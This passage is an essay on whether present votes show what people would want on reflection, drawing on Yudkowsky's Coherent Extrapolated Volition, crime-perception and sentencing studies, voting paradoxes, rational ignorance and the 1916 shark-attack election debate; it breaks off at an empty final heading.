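# Whether present voting shows what people would want if they grew up

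## Votes, wants and what people would want on reflection

Democracies settle questions by counting what people choose on a particular day. People make those choices with limited knowledge and little time, and many later change their minds. Philosophers and political scientists therefore ask how a vote relates to what the same person would want if they knew more, thought longer and matured. If most voters back a party that promises longer prison sentences, for example, the count establishes what they chose, but not whether they would choose it again after learning how crime rates have changed and what long sentences do, and after thinking it over at a calmer time.

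A *vote* is the choice a person records in an election or referendum. A *present preference* is what the person now favours, whether or not their vote expresses it. For example, someone may oppose longer prison sentences but vote for a party that supports them because of its tax policy. An *informed preference* is what the person would favour if they knew the relevant facts and kept the same basic values. An *idealised preference* is what they would favour under conditions that a theory counts as ideal, such as full information, clear reasoning and calm. Philosophers disagree about which conditions to include.

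Votes, present preferences, informed preferences and idealised preferences are progressively harder to observe. An official can count votes, and a pollster can ask people what they want now. Informed and idealised preferences are what someone would want in a situation they are not in, so researchers have to infer them.

### A decision and the want behind it

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a paper about what an advanced AI should aim at, uses an example with two boxes to explain how a person can choose one thing and want another. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses it is in box A and asks for that box. His decision is for box A, but his *volition* is for box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what a person would want once their mistakes were corrected. A friend who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has done what he asked without helping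 him.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for saying that Fred wants box B, even though he asked for box A. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A, and will predictably wish he had picked the other one. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and named box A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where it was, he would have asked for box B. All of these reasons support the same conclusion about Fred, so it hardly matters which one we rely on. In politics they can support different conclusions, because a voter may come to regret a vote that wasn't based on a mistake.

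Fred's case is also easy because he would agree as soon as someone opened the boxes. Yudkowsky calls this a short *distance*, meaning that the volition would be easy to explain to the person as they are now. The person's actual decision, or in politics their vote, has zero distance. At medium distance, the person would need extended education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious in retrospect. At long distance, the present person would find the volition incomprehensible.

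Sometimes there is no clear answer to what a person would want, however far we extrapolate. Suppose Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition on this point *muddled*. A voter who won't look at any figures on prison, but would be furious to learn that longer sentences had achieved nothing, is muddled in much the same way.

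### The sentencing voter

Suppose a man has three reasons for voting for longer prison sentences. He believes crime is rising, he is angry because someone burgled his house last month, and he thinks offenders deserve longer terms than they get.

A person might vote for longer burglary sentences because he believes crime is rising, because he is angry, and because he thinks burglars deserve four years rather than two. Crime figures can refute the belief, and the anger may pass in a year without any new figures. But once he is calm and knows that crime is falling, he could still think, without contradiction, that burglars deserve four years. So a vote that rests partly on error can still match what the voter would want on reflection, if his view of what burglars deserve would have been enough to lead him to the same choice.

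Plenty of people share his belief about crime, and are wrong. Lopez and Graham (2026), in *Perception and Reality*, analysed decades of Gallup polls and found that between 2005 and 2024 an average of 69% of Americans said crime had risen over the past year, though it fell in nearly every one of those years. Asher (2026), in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*, reports that the figure in Gallup's latest poll was down to 46%, the lowest since 2001. But the belief also shifts with the party in power. From 2024 to 2026, while crime was falling, the share of Republicans who said it was rising dropped from 90% to 35%, and the share of Democrats who said so rose from 29% to 45%.

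Accurate figures do correct people's beliefs about crime rates, at least for a while. In *Reducing Bias in Citizens’ Perception of Crime Rates*, Larsen and Olsen put the true burglary rate into a direct mail campaign and followed a panel of 4,895 people. Misperceptions fell substantially, and the effect was still detectable several weeks later. In the survey experiments of *Explaining Misperceptions of Crime*, people readily updated their beliefs when they saw accurate statistics, though less so when the statistics appeared in a typical crime story.

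In two experiments, showing people accurate crime trends did not weaken their demand for harsh sentences. In *Perceptions of Crime and Punitive Attitudes*, Landry (2018) showed some respondents a graph of the long decline in violent crime. They revised their view of the trend, but their attitudes to punishment did not differ significantly from those of a control group, even among people who had been wrong about the trend beforehand. In *Crime trend perceptions, negative emotions, and public punitiveness*, Shi (2022) ran a similar test on a national sample of 441. Correct figures did not reduce anger about crime or fear of it, and they raised support for punitive policies.

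Two survey experiments are limited evidence, but Landry offers a plausible explanation of why the link might fail. People who already favour harsh punishment may believe that crime is rising because that belief justifies their preference. Lopez and Graham's data fit this explanation, though they can't show whether the preference leads to the belief or the belief to the preference. Respondents who favoured the death penalty had 47% higher odds of saying that national crime was up, after controlling for many other characteristics. So a voter's stated reason may not be what motivates his vote, and refuting it may then not change how he votes.

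The argument from rising crime also depends on a second premise, that longer sentences will reduce crime. Evidence against that premise seems to matter a good deal more. Rose, Kuiper and colleagues (2024), in *Can criminology sway the public?*, asked 330 American adults to imagine themselves as policy makers facing a wave of burglaries, armed robberies or homicides, with no money for more police but the power to double prison sentences. Half first read a short summary of criminological research, according to which there is no conclusive evidence that harsher sentences deter crime, and the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. These readers were much less willing to double sentences. The summary accounted for about a fifth of the variation in answers, and its effect did not differ significantly between homicide and burglary.

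The wording of the question probably helped. Participants rated statements about what they would do "to effectively prevent" or "to effectively reduce" the crime, so the question was already about deterrence. Someone who wanted longer sentences because offenders deserve them had no good way to say so.

An older exercise gave people's beliefs about what criminals deserve more chance to show. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the first deliberative poll, which surveyed a random sample before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion. It brought 301 people to Manchester for a weekend in 1994 to talk about crime. Crime was rising in Britain then, so nobody could talk the participants out of believing that it was. But the share who thought prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%, as Kirby reported in *The Independent*. On a five-point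 scale, average support for stiffer sentences fell from 4.18 to 3.79. Average support for restoring the death penalty barely changed, going from 3.80 to 3.79, and support for making life sentences mean life was just as steady.

These results are roughly what one would see if people wanted more prison because they thought it worked, and wanted the gravest penalties because they thought some criminals deserved them. They don't prove this, because people also support the death penalty as a deterrent and the event had no true control group. Also, although average support for the death penalty held steady, only 58% of participants gave exactly the same answer on it both times.

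Real voters' anger about crime is hard to separate from their beliefs about it. Lopez and Graham found that each further type of crime a household had suffered in the past year raised by about 30% the odds of believing that national crime was up, and by 56% the odds of believing that local crime was up. So a burglary can make a voter angry and also lead him to believe that crime is rising. Shi found that belief in rising crime was linked to punitive attitudes, partly through anger. Correct figures did not reduce that anger. Time might, but the voter would then have lost one of his reasons without learning anything.

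### Three senses of growing up

Suppose that a year later the man is no longer angry or much interested in longer prison sentences. Whether he has corrected a mistake or merely changed depends on what "growing up" means, and the phrase has at least three senses.

A person may correct errors by standards they already hold. For example, a voter who supports longer prison sentences because he wants less crime may drop that demand when he learns that they won't reduce it. As in the example of Fred and the diamond, he knows more or reasons more carefully, but his goal is the same.

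A person may also become more like the person they wish to be. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. If we could look inside Fred's mind, we would find that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. We would also find that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he hated less, he would disown the plan and be horrified that he had made it. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, and calls this a medium-distance inference. He suspects that if people could routinely modify their own minds, this case would seem as obvious as the one with the boxes.

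The inference still relies on Fred's own standard, so it is more than an outsider's disapproval. The same test works for the man whose house was burgled. If he thinks that nobody should set a punishment in anger, then by his own standard his anger distorted his judgment, and his calmer preference is the better guide to what he really wants. But if he thinks that anger is the right response to a wrong, and that a man who has stopped feeling it has only forgotten what happened to him, then by that standard his calmer preference a year later is not a correction.

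People's views can also change with age for no reason their younger selves would have accepted. A man may support long prison sentences at thirty and oppose them at sixty, or the reverse, because he moved to a quieter street or his temper changed. This doesn't show that his earlier vote was a mistake, since at thirty he could just as fairly have called the later vote a mistake.

The grounds that gave the same answer in Fred's case give different answers here. The sixty-year-old may well regret his old vote, and a good psychologist might have predicted the regret. But at thirty he was not wanting one thing and asking for another, as Fred was when he asked for box A, and no fact would have changed his choice. Predictable regret is therefore not enough to show that a vote was mistaken. Ageing often brings knowledge and self-control, and a change of mind that results from them can count as a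 correction, but the passing of time itself is no further reason to count it as one.

### Evidence and authority

The claim that a vote is poor evidence of someone's mature wants is about that person's mind, so it doesn't establish that others may disregard the vote. That conclusion needs a further premise about who has the authority to overrule whom. People often omit this premise, as when they argue that a referendum result should not stand because the voters were ignorant.

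Whether a vote is binding is a separate question from whether it shows what people would want on reflection. An election result normally binds even when surveys show that most voters were wrong about whether crime was rising or falling. A government might know from research that its citizens would vote for shorter prison sentences after a week of study, and still have no right to shorten them against the result of last month's referendum. Besides revealing what people want, votes give each person an equal say, let people remove those who govern them, and settle disputes in a way the losers can usually accept.

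Yudkowsky argues that among humans, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks people are unreliable at working out what others would want and have a strong evolved tendency to interfere in others' lives for their supposed good. He calls society's exceptions, such as parents and children, dangerous. He does not extend the rule to a wish-granting genie. He thinks a genie that explained why Fred's wish was dangerous, then granted it because Fred insisted, would not be helping him.

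Elsewhere in the paper he discusses coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal to act on what humanity would agree in wanting if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. He writes that direct voting is a bad idea because people's decisions are "incoherent with their volitions", but that their votes could decide matters directly once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. This makes a vote's authority depend on how well it shows what people would want on reflection. Someone could accept everything he says about the evidence and still reject this view, because they think voters should have a say in decisions that will bind them, whether or not they have their facts right.

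## The argument that humanity would outgrow its present politics

Yudkowsky's remark that direct voting is a bad idea belongs to a wider view, that many present political preferences are errors people would give up if they grew up. This report calls it the *outgrowing view*, a term Yudkowsky doesn't use. He gives a general reason to distrust votes but doesn't predict which policies people would abandon. He thought arguing about whether extrapolated wishes would favour Democrats or Republicans was a distraction, and he announced that anyone who wanted to debate such outcomes on his mailing list would first have to donate to his institute, at $10 for 48 hours or $200 for a year.

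### Democracy's "known bugs"

Yudkowsky (2003) had been blunter a year earlier. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, an email about a critique of his institute's plans, he wrote that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that "Democracy has known bugs". He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew, and that people with an electoral mandate lacked the humility to survive the arrival of machines smarter than themselves. This is a complaint about competence, because a legislature could be hopeless at a technical problem even if the votes that elected it expressed exactly what the voters wanted.

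In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky writes that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) contains a built-in switch to direct voting "when people are grown enough to handle it". Until then, a person's immediate decision counts for something, but their future self may override it if that self "would predictably shriek in horror". So he objects to voting too early, and expects that objection to lapse.

His main evidence is that, he thinks, humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over a few thousand years, and he wonders whether we too will soon look like barbarians. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage. Others would be horrified that federal law had imposed an opinion on whether black people were people, instead of letting the whites in each state vote on it.

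Hardly anyone now thinks such a vote should have settled the matter. But the example is better evidence that a majority can be wrong than that its members would have changed their minds. The views of their descendants in 2000 don't show what the voters of 1800 would have concluded with more knowledge and time.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had criticised earlier guidelines from Yudkowsky's institute, also criticised the new proposal in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005). He granted that it no longer depended on undefined terms such as "good" and "mistaken", but objected that it told people to ignore the politics of AI. He argued that the US government would take over any small group that succeeded. He also pointed out that a prediction of what humanity would want is a range of possible futures, and there may be no single volition that fits them all.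 He thought the theory assumed a "final" state of humanity, whereas history looks like an endless process. He preferred a machine that kept interacting with people and learned from their happiness and unhappiness.

The objection about a final state is only partly fair. Yudkowsky describes CEV as a starting procedure that could rewrite itself or hand over to something else, and he wants it to leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable. Hibbard's point about the range of futures is harder to answer, since Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent.

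### What growing up would involve

CEV would follow the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. Yudkowsky illustrates this for one person by imagining inserting new knowledge into their mind, having them think for a year, or seeing what they would believe after growing up for fifty years. The procedure would try to predict the result without doing any of this to anybody. Some of the changes in the definition are much easier to defend as corrections than others.

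"Knew more" is the clause that applies to Fred and the diamond, and to a voter who wants longer prison sentences only because he thinks crime is rising.

"Thought faster" also includes thinking better. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it. They would still want the banana and would have learned no new facts, but they would have worked the problem out. A voter who supports both a large tax cut and a smaller deficit may be in the same position, if an evening with figures he already has would show him that he must choose between them.

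The clause "were more the people we wished we were" removes Fred's plan to kill Steve. Yudkowsky uses *human* for what we are and *humane* for what we, being human, wish we were. No fact about the world settles what someone would want under this clause, because that depends on what sort of person they hope to be, and they may not have decided. Yudkowsky allows that the clause can make a person's volition either more or less predictable. Someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But if someone is unsure what kind of person to become, every later choice that depends on that is also uncertain.

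Yudkowsky includes the phrase "had grown up farther together" because people don't mature alone. His procedure has to predict how people would argue with and change each other, including through social pressures that make them kinder, rather than extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions in a padded cell. It may leave out some influences, such as his example of the most appealing trash-talk television show. In the sentencing case, a voter might spend years among neighbours who have been burgled and neighbours whose sons are in prison, and reach a view he would not have reached by reading. But somebody has to decide which neighbours and television programmes count as part of growing up.

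Yudkowsky's rule for such decisions is that they must start from the person's own judgment. He explains it with a made-up word, "flongy". Asking what definition of "flongy" someone would choose if they were flongier doesn't work, because you would already need to know what the word means. He instead asks what definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, then asks the resulting, wiser person the same question again. The rule is meant to stop the person doing the extrapolating from imposing their own idea of a wise voter.

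### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and says they are ad hoc. One of them, *spread*, measures how unpredictable the extrapolation is. You may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events nobody can foresee or compute. A voter might end a year's study either for or against longer sentences, depending on which book she happened to open first. We could then give only a probability for her mature view.

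*Muddle* is the kind of contradiction Fred shows when he won't discuss being wrong about box A but would be indignant to find it empty. A voter has a muddled preference about the budget if he would be furious about any tax rise and equally furious about the cuts needed to avoid one. With more information, he might understand exactly what the choices are and still be just as furious about all of them.

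*Distance*, the difficulty of explaining a volition to the person as they are now, matters more for proposals than for warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. In politics, a distant extrapolation would likewise be a better reason to block an irreversible law than to impose a new one. But he was unsure whether such rules belonged in the starting procedure, because they might make its first mistakes too hard to undo.

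The strength and clarity of people's preferences also affect how CEV combines them. Yudkowsky says that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60%. An election can't do this directly, since someone who barely cares has the same vote as someone who cares about nothing else. So CEV could differ from an election result even if nobody changed sides.

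### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky does not set the argument out step by step. A reconstruction needs at least four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's choice can miss what that person wants.
2. Votes often miss what voters want, in ways that do not cancel out.
3. Some process of growth would correct this, and its results would still be the voters' own wants.
4. The voters' grown-up wants would agree enough to give an answer.

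Conclusion: present votes should not settle lasting matters.

Fred's choice of the wrong box is enough to establish premise 1. Premise 2 is a much stronger claim, because widespread error need not change a result. Suppose 60 people in 100 vote for longer prison sentences and 40 against, and 10 on each side would switch if they understood the issue. The result would still be 60 to 40. If 20 supporters and 5 opponents would switch, the proposal would lose 45 to 55. The argument therefore needs errors that favour one side. Yudkowsky asserts that people's decisions don't fit their volitions, but he gives no measurement of how often this happens or which side it favours.

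Premise 3 requires a process that removes a voter's errors and leaves him with wants the original voter would recognise as his own. A process could do the first without the second. Yudkowsky gives himself as an example. He used to be a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest interference without consent. "I learned more, thought longer, and now I'm not sure," he writes. He presents this as a gain in caution, but a libertarian who knew all the same things could reply that Yudkowsky had only lost confidence in a good principle. Unless one of these descriptions is better supported by the younger Yudkowsky's own standards, his further learning and thought don't show whether he corrected an error.

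Yudkowsky supports premise 4 by pointing out that many disagreements come from different guesses about facts, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out while love tends to add up. For example, Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. Agreement alone would not make the answer good, because most people might stay selfish even after extrapolation, as Yudkowsky admits.

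The step to the conclusion depends on the word "lasting", because voters who grow up can replace a government they elected by mistake at the next election, but they can't undo an irreversible decision. Even for lasting decisions, the conclusion requires a better guide than votes, as well as the premise about authority from the previous section. Nobody can observe what voters would want after fifty years of growth. Votes may be a poor measure of it, but they may still be more reliable than the guess of a politician or philosopher who claims to know.

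### Later versions

A later account of CEV is on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky contributed to. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists three ways to extrapolate one person's wants: more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and greater self-knowledge, with perhaps more self-control. In one of its examples, someone believes he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. If he could see a printout of all his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind about the ban.

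The page also answers people who would have a powerful AI simply promote liberal democratic values. They might well want to adjust their definition of those values after further discussion, and they would not want to be stuck with the first version a million years later. The ancient Greeks, given the same choice, would have chosen glorious deaths in battle. But Arbital adds that not every change is an improvement, and that calling a move towards liberal values progress assumes we already know the right answer. Asking what people will think in a thousand years doesn't solve this, since by then they may have accidentally altered their own brains and "blissed themselves out". Progress has to mean something like change that comes from learning facts, hearing more arguments or understanding oneself better. This definition fills a gap in the comparison between 1800 and 2000, which assumed that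 later opinion was better without saying why.

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares (2022), a colleague of Yudkowsky's, applies the idea to decisions that nobody could later undo. He says it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago, and would be one if any modern society did so now. He doesn't want a company, a government or his own circle to decide the long-term future. He also rejects fixing every aspect of it at once through a "binding humanity-wide popular vote". He would first end the immediate danger from AI, and put off lasting decisions until people have had time to think and civilisation has had time to mature.

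This argument assumes less than the 2004 one. Someone could believe that today's votes express today's values perfectly and still agree with Soares, because they think those values may improve. The argument gives them no reason to distrust an ordinary election, which voters can reverse a few years later. Soares rejects a vote that would bind people before they have had a chance to learn what the voters didn't know.

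AI companies now face a small version of the problem whenever a user gives a model an instruction. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models, says that helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", rather than "naive instruction-following", and should treat people as adults who can determine what is good for them. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand human intentions and values as well as specific instructions, and *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. *OpenAI Updates Its Model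 Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a passage from the revised text about a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide "as a decision the user has already made". The same passage warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". OpenAI thus accepts that an instruction can miss what a person wants, but still won't let a prediction replace the instruction. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, which explained the earlier Spec, said that training models to choose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of the social good would leave the company judging morality on a very broad scale.

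### Votes as settled values

One rival to the outgrowing view is that votes mostly show people's settled values. Voters get many details wrong, but they don't need the details to know whether they care more about punishment or rehabilitation, or about lower taxes or better services. They have usually heard the other side's case in several campaigns and rejected it each time. If their stated reasons turn out to be false, they may keep the preference because it never rested on those reasons.

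The evidence on crime gives the rival view some support. Telling people the correct crime trends did not reduce their demand for harsh punishment in Landry's or Shi's experiment, and average support for the death penalty barely changed in the first deliberative poll. The rival view can also account for the Americans of 1800. Perhaps the white majority understood its own wishes well enough, but those wishes were wrong, and later generations held different values. Calling this growing up would treat a change in who made up the population as if it were one person learning.

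But support for longer sentences did fall in the same poll, and it was much lower among people in Rose and colleagues' experiment who had read about the research. These people's values didn't fix their view of the policy. A preference can also be stable because the person refuses to look at anything that might change it, as with Fred and his boxes. So the rival view is probably right about some votes and wrong about others, and it is most plausible where people want the policy for its own sake.

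### No fact about grown-up wants

The other rival denies that there is a fact about what voters would want if they grew up. It can accept that Fred wants box B, because he has one goal and lacks only the fact that decides how to reach it. But growing up changes many things, and the result may depend on the order in which they change. Suppose the sentencing voter reads the research on deterrence, then meets burglary victims, and comes to favour short sentences. Had she met the victims first, she would have come to favour long ones. In both cases she is calm, consistent, well informed and content with her conclusion. There are then two answers to what she would want if she grew up, and nothing about her present self makes one of them the right one.

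A reader of Soares's post argued in the comments that human values do not all converge on a single endpoint under reflection. Different starting points may lead to different endpoints, and so may different ways of reflecting. He compared this to extending a railway line past its last shared station, where the track could continue in several directions, none of them neutral. Whoever picks the procedure for reflection does so by their own values. He did not think this was a disaster, but he thought people should stop calling the procedure neutral.

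Another commenter replied that he expected plenty of agreement on questions such as whether it is bad to enslave people, and less on chocolate versus vanilla ice cream, where people can simply make different choices. That answer works well for both examples, but the length of a burglary sentence is a harder case, because everyone has to live under the same law and thoughtful people may never agree on it. Arbital recommends that an AI leave alone any matter on which extrapolated wishes don't cohere, but a legislature has to set some sentence for burglary.

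If this rival view is right about an issue, there is no fact about what people would want on reflection, so the vote cannot be evidence of it. Critics could still show that the voters had the crime figures wrong, but they could not then claim that the voters wanted the opposite deep down.

### What could count against the outgrowing view

Anyone who dislikes a result can call it immature. A thought experiment by Yudkowsky unintentionally shows how easy this is. He imagines unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers who fear making a mistake with a powerful AI. He thinks they would agree to extrapolate all humanity's wishes a fairly long way, because they would expect everyone to come to accept Islam. He would agree to the same procedure but expect a quite different result. He considers this an advantage, since opponents can accept the method before they know the answer. Arbital makes a similar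 comparison with two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it. But the physicists can do the experiment, while nobody can let humanity grow up for fifty years and then check the result, so both sides can go on believing that maturity would prove them right.

In the discussion under Soares's post, the commenter who expected agreement about slavery also wrote that Catholicism is not stable under reflection "because it's false". He may be right about Catholicism, but he inferred what Catholics would come to believe from his own beliefs, and a Catholic could just as easily infer the opposite. Neither inference is evidence of where reflection leads.

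A defender can also keep changing the procedure until it gives the expected result. Yudkowsky would allow only a few attempts at defining what humanity "wants" if the first gave no coherent answer. After a dozen attempts, according to Arbital, the version that finally passed would probably just be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. The same problem arises when a critic of an election imagines voters with more and more education until they agree with him.

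To make the view testable, its defenders would have to say in advance which preference they expect people to outgrow, what would change it, in which direction, and why the voters themselves should accept the change as an improvement. Premise 2 would then fail for an issue if voters learned the relevant facts, had time to think and kept their preferences, or if they changed sides in both directions without changing the result. If two fair courses of study that presented the same material in a different order led similar people to lasting but opposite conclusions, that would be evidence against premise 3 and for the view that there is no fact to find. If people moved further apart as they learned more, that would count against premise 4.

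The defender can reasonably answer that a weekend of discussion, or even a year, is not fifty years of growing up, because CEV imagines far more improvement than any experiment provides. But by Yudkowsky's measure, a longer extrapolation has more distance and usually more spread, and he asks for much higher standards of predictability before anyone acts on one. So a defender who relies on fifty years of growth can keep the general claim that people would outgrow much of their politics, but has little basis for arguing against any particular vote.

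## What a vote measures and when its errors cancel

The outgrowing view holds only if some votes fail to reflect what voters want, and if this happens more often on one side than the other. It can happen because the vote doesn't express what the person favours on polling day, or because that preference rests on a mistake. More knowledge and maturity would help with the mistake, but even a perfectly wise voter can choose only from the names on the ballot.

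### Parties, tactics and the order of votes

In most elections people choose between parties, each with policies on many issues. Suppose five people care about prisons, tax and housing, and each votes for the party they agree with on most of the three. Two agree with the Green party on all three. The other three each agree with the Blue party on two issues and with the Greens on one, a different one for each voter. Blue wins by three votes to two, yet on every issue three of the five prefer the Green policy. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Nobody in the example is ignorant or confused, but it would be wrong to take the result as support for Blue's prison policy.

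Parties also influence which issues voters get to decide. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* that when there are only a few large parties, they can agree to keep a subject out of their campaigns. He says politicians built the first modern party system, in the United States, partly to keep slavery off the agenda, and that this worked for about 25 years. Votes from those years are therefore poor evidence of what voters thought about slavery.

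Some people deliberately vote for a candidate who isn't their favourite. If polls put three candidates at 40%, 35% and 25%, a supporter of the third may vote for the second to keep out the first. Even people who all want the same outcome can have a reason to vote against what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the example of a juror, one of nine, who thinks the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case, four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent, which makes innocence more likely than she had thought, so she votes to acquit. If all nine reason like this, they acquit a defendant they all believe is guilty.

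A majority decision can also depend on the order in which a group takes its votes. Suppose three councillors have one budget for dealing with burglary and rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Longer sentences | More police | Rehabilitation |
| Ben | More police | Rehabilitation | Longer sentences |
| Cara | Rehabilitation | Longer sentences | More police |

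Ann and Cara prefer longer sentences to more police, Ann and Ben prefer more police to rehabilitation, and Ben and Cara prefer rehabilitation to longer sentences. So every option loses to one of the others by two votes to one. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician.

If the council first votes between sentences and police, sentences win and then lose to rehabilitation. If it starts with police against rehabilitation, police win and then lose to sentences. If it starts with sentences against rehabilitation, rehabilitation wins and then loses to police. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. Growing up wouldn't necessarily help, because each councillor's ranking is consistent and might not change after fifty years of reflection. If none of the three changed, there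 would still be no option that a majority preferred to both of the others.

### Why voters know little, and what else they vote for

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that it often makes sense for voters to stay ignorant. Learning about policy takes time, and voters get almost nothing in return because a single vote almost never decides an election. Economists call this *rational ignorance*. Somin points out that it applies to generous people as much as to selfish ones. A generous person will usually do more good by giving an evening to a charity than by studying the budget to cast a better vote.

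Voters seem to know very little about politics. Somin used the 2000 National Election Study, a large American survey, to build a test of 31 mostly basic political questions. The average respondent got 14.4 right, only about six more than expected from guessing. In 2004, almost 70% of Americans did not know that Congress had recently added a prescription drug benefit to Medicare, which Somin calls the largest new federal entitlement in decades.

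Someone with a low score may still have voted correctly, because people can use shortcuts. A voter who has never read a manifesto may know that one party usually cuts taxes and the other usually raises them. Somin replies that a party label helps people guess what a candidate will do, but not whether those policies will work. In the sentencing case, voters may be able to use the label to find the party that wants longer sentences, but a voter who wants less burglary also needs to know whether longer sentences reduce it.

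The small chance that one vote will decide an election also affects what people vote for. Suppose a voter would gain $1,000 if her side won, and has a one in a million chance of casting the deciding vote. The chance of getting that money makes her vote worth only a tenth of a cent to her. Even a little satisfaction from declaring what she stands for will matter more. The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky developed this idea of *expressive voting* in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). On their account, voting can be more like cheering for a team than buying a car.

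An expressive vote may be better or worse evidence of what someone would want on reflection than a vote cast for its results. A man may vote for harsh sentences to show that he sides with burglary victims, though he would hesitate if the decision were his alone and he had to pay for the prisons. Another may vote for generous foreign aid because he would like to be a generous person, though he might keep the money if he had the deciding vote. Yudkowsky's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" would still favour the generous vote.

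### The shark attacks of 1916

One shortcut, voting out a government if things have gone badly under it, seems to need hardly any knowledge. Somin grants that this works for large and obvious failures, and his examples include the American elections of 1932 and 1980. But it works badly if voters also punish governments for bad luck.

The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels think voters' errors often lean the same way and so don't cancel. Their best-known example is from the New Jersey shore, where sharks killed four people in the summer of 1916. Resorts were about three-quarters empty in high season, and some people blamed President Woodrow Wilson, who was up for re-election that November. Achen and Bartels compared the four beach counties with the rest of the state, allowing for how each county had voted in 1912. They estimated that the attacks cost Wilson about 3 percentage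 points in the beach counties. In each of the two beach towns where sharks had attacked, his share fell by more than 8 points.

Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, looked for the same effect elsewhere. They matched all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012 to county election results. They estimated that an attack lowered the vote for the president's party in that county by 0.5 points on average, which they could not distinguish from zero.

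They also reran the New Jersey county comparison in 396 ways, varying which counties counted as affected, which one to leave out, and how to allow for counties run by party machines. The effect was not statistically significant in 74% of these versions. When they compared beach towns with nearby towns across all four beach counties, they found no sign that the beach towns had turned against Wilson. The estimated difference was 0.4 points in his favour.

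Fowler and Hall then compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 state results from elections with no recent shark attack. In 32% of them, they got an estimate as large as the one for New Jersey in 1916. Coastal and inland voting evidently diverges fairly often for other reasons. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* therefore puts the probability of seeing such a large effect by chance at about 0.32, rather than the roughly 0.01 that Achen and Bartels reported.

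Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, reply that they never claimed that shark attacks generally affect elections. They see no reason to expect an effect from most attacks, because most don't ruin a tourist season and nobody blames the president for them. They defend their treatment of New Jersey with local history. For example, they left out Essex County because its Democratic boss had fought Wilson in 1912, which made that year a bad baseline. When they allowed for immigrant and urban areas in several other ways, the estimated loss stayed between 2.8 and 3.7 points. They also say everyone knows that coastal counties can swing differently in elections without shark attacks, and that other causes of a swing don't rule out an effect of sharks in 1916.

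Achen and Bartels defend the size of their estimate fairly well, since Fowler and Hall's own main alternatives for the counties still give a loss of 2 to 3 points. Their answer about the elections without sharks is weaker. If gaps this large appear in a third of those elections, finding one in 1916 is not much evidence that sharks caused it. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) takes up the New Jersey case again and notes that recent studies of "irrelevant events" have reached contrasting conclusions. Achen and Bartels also have broader evidence, from droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century, that voters punish governments for the weather most of the time. They complain that Fowler and Hall ignored this evidence.

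Voters who punished Wilson were not necessarily making a mistake, either. Fowler and Hall mention an argument that a disaster can reveal how well a government prepares for and responds to emergencies. A hotel owner who thought the federal government had been slow to help could reasonably hold that against Wilson without blaming him for the shark attacks. But if she was just angry about her empty rooms, better information or a calmer mood might have changed her vote. Even 3 points of such votes would have changed the result only in a close race, and Wilson lost New Jersey by more than ten points.

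### How many voters would have to change sides

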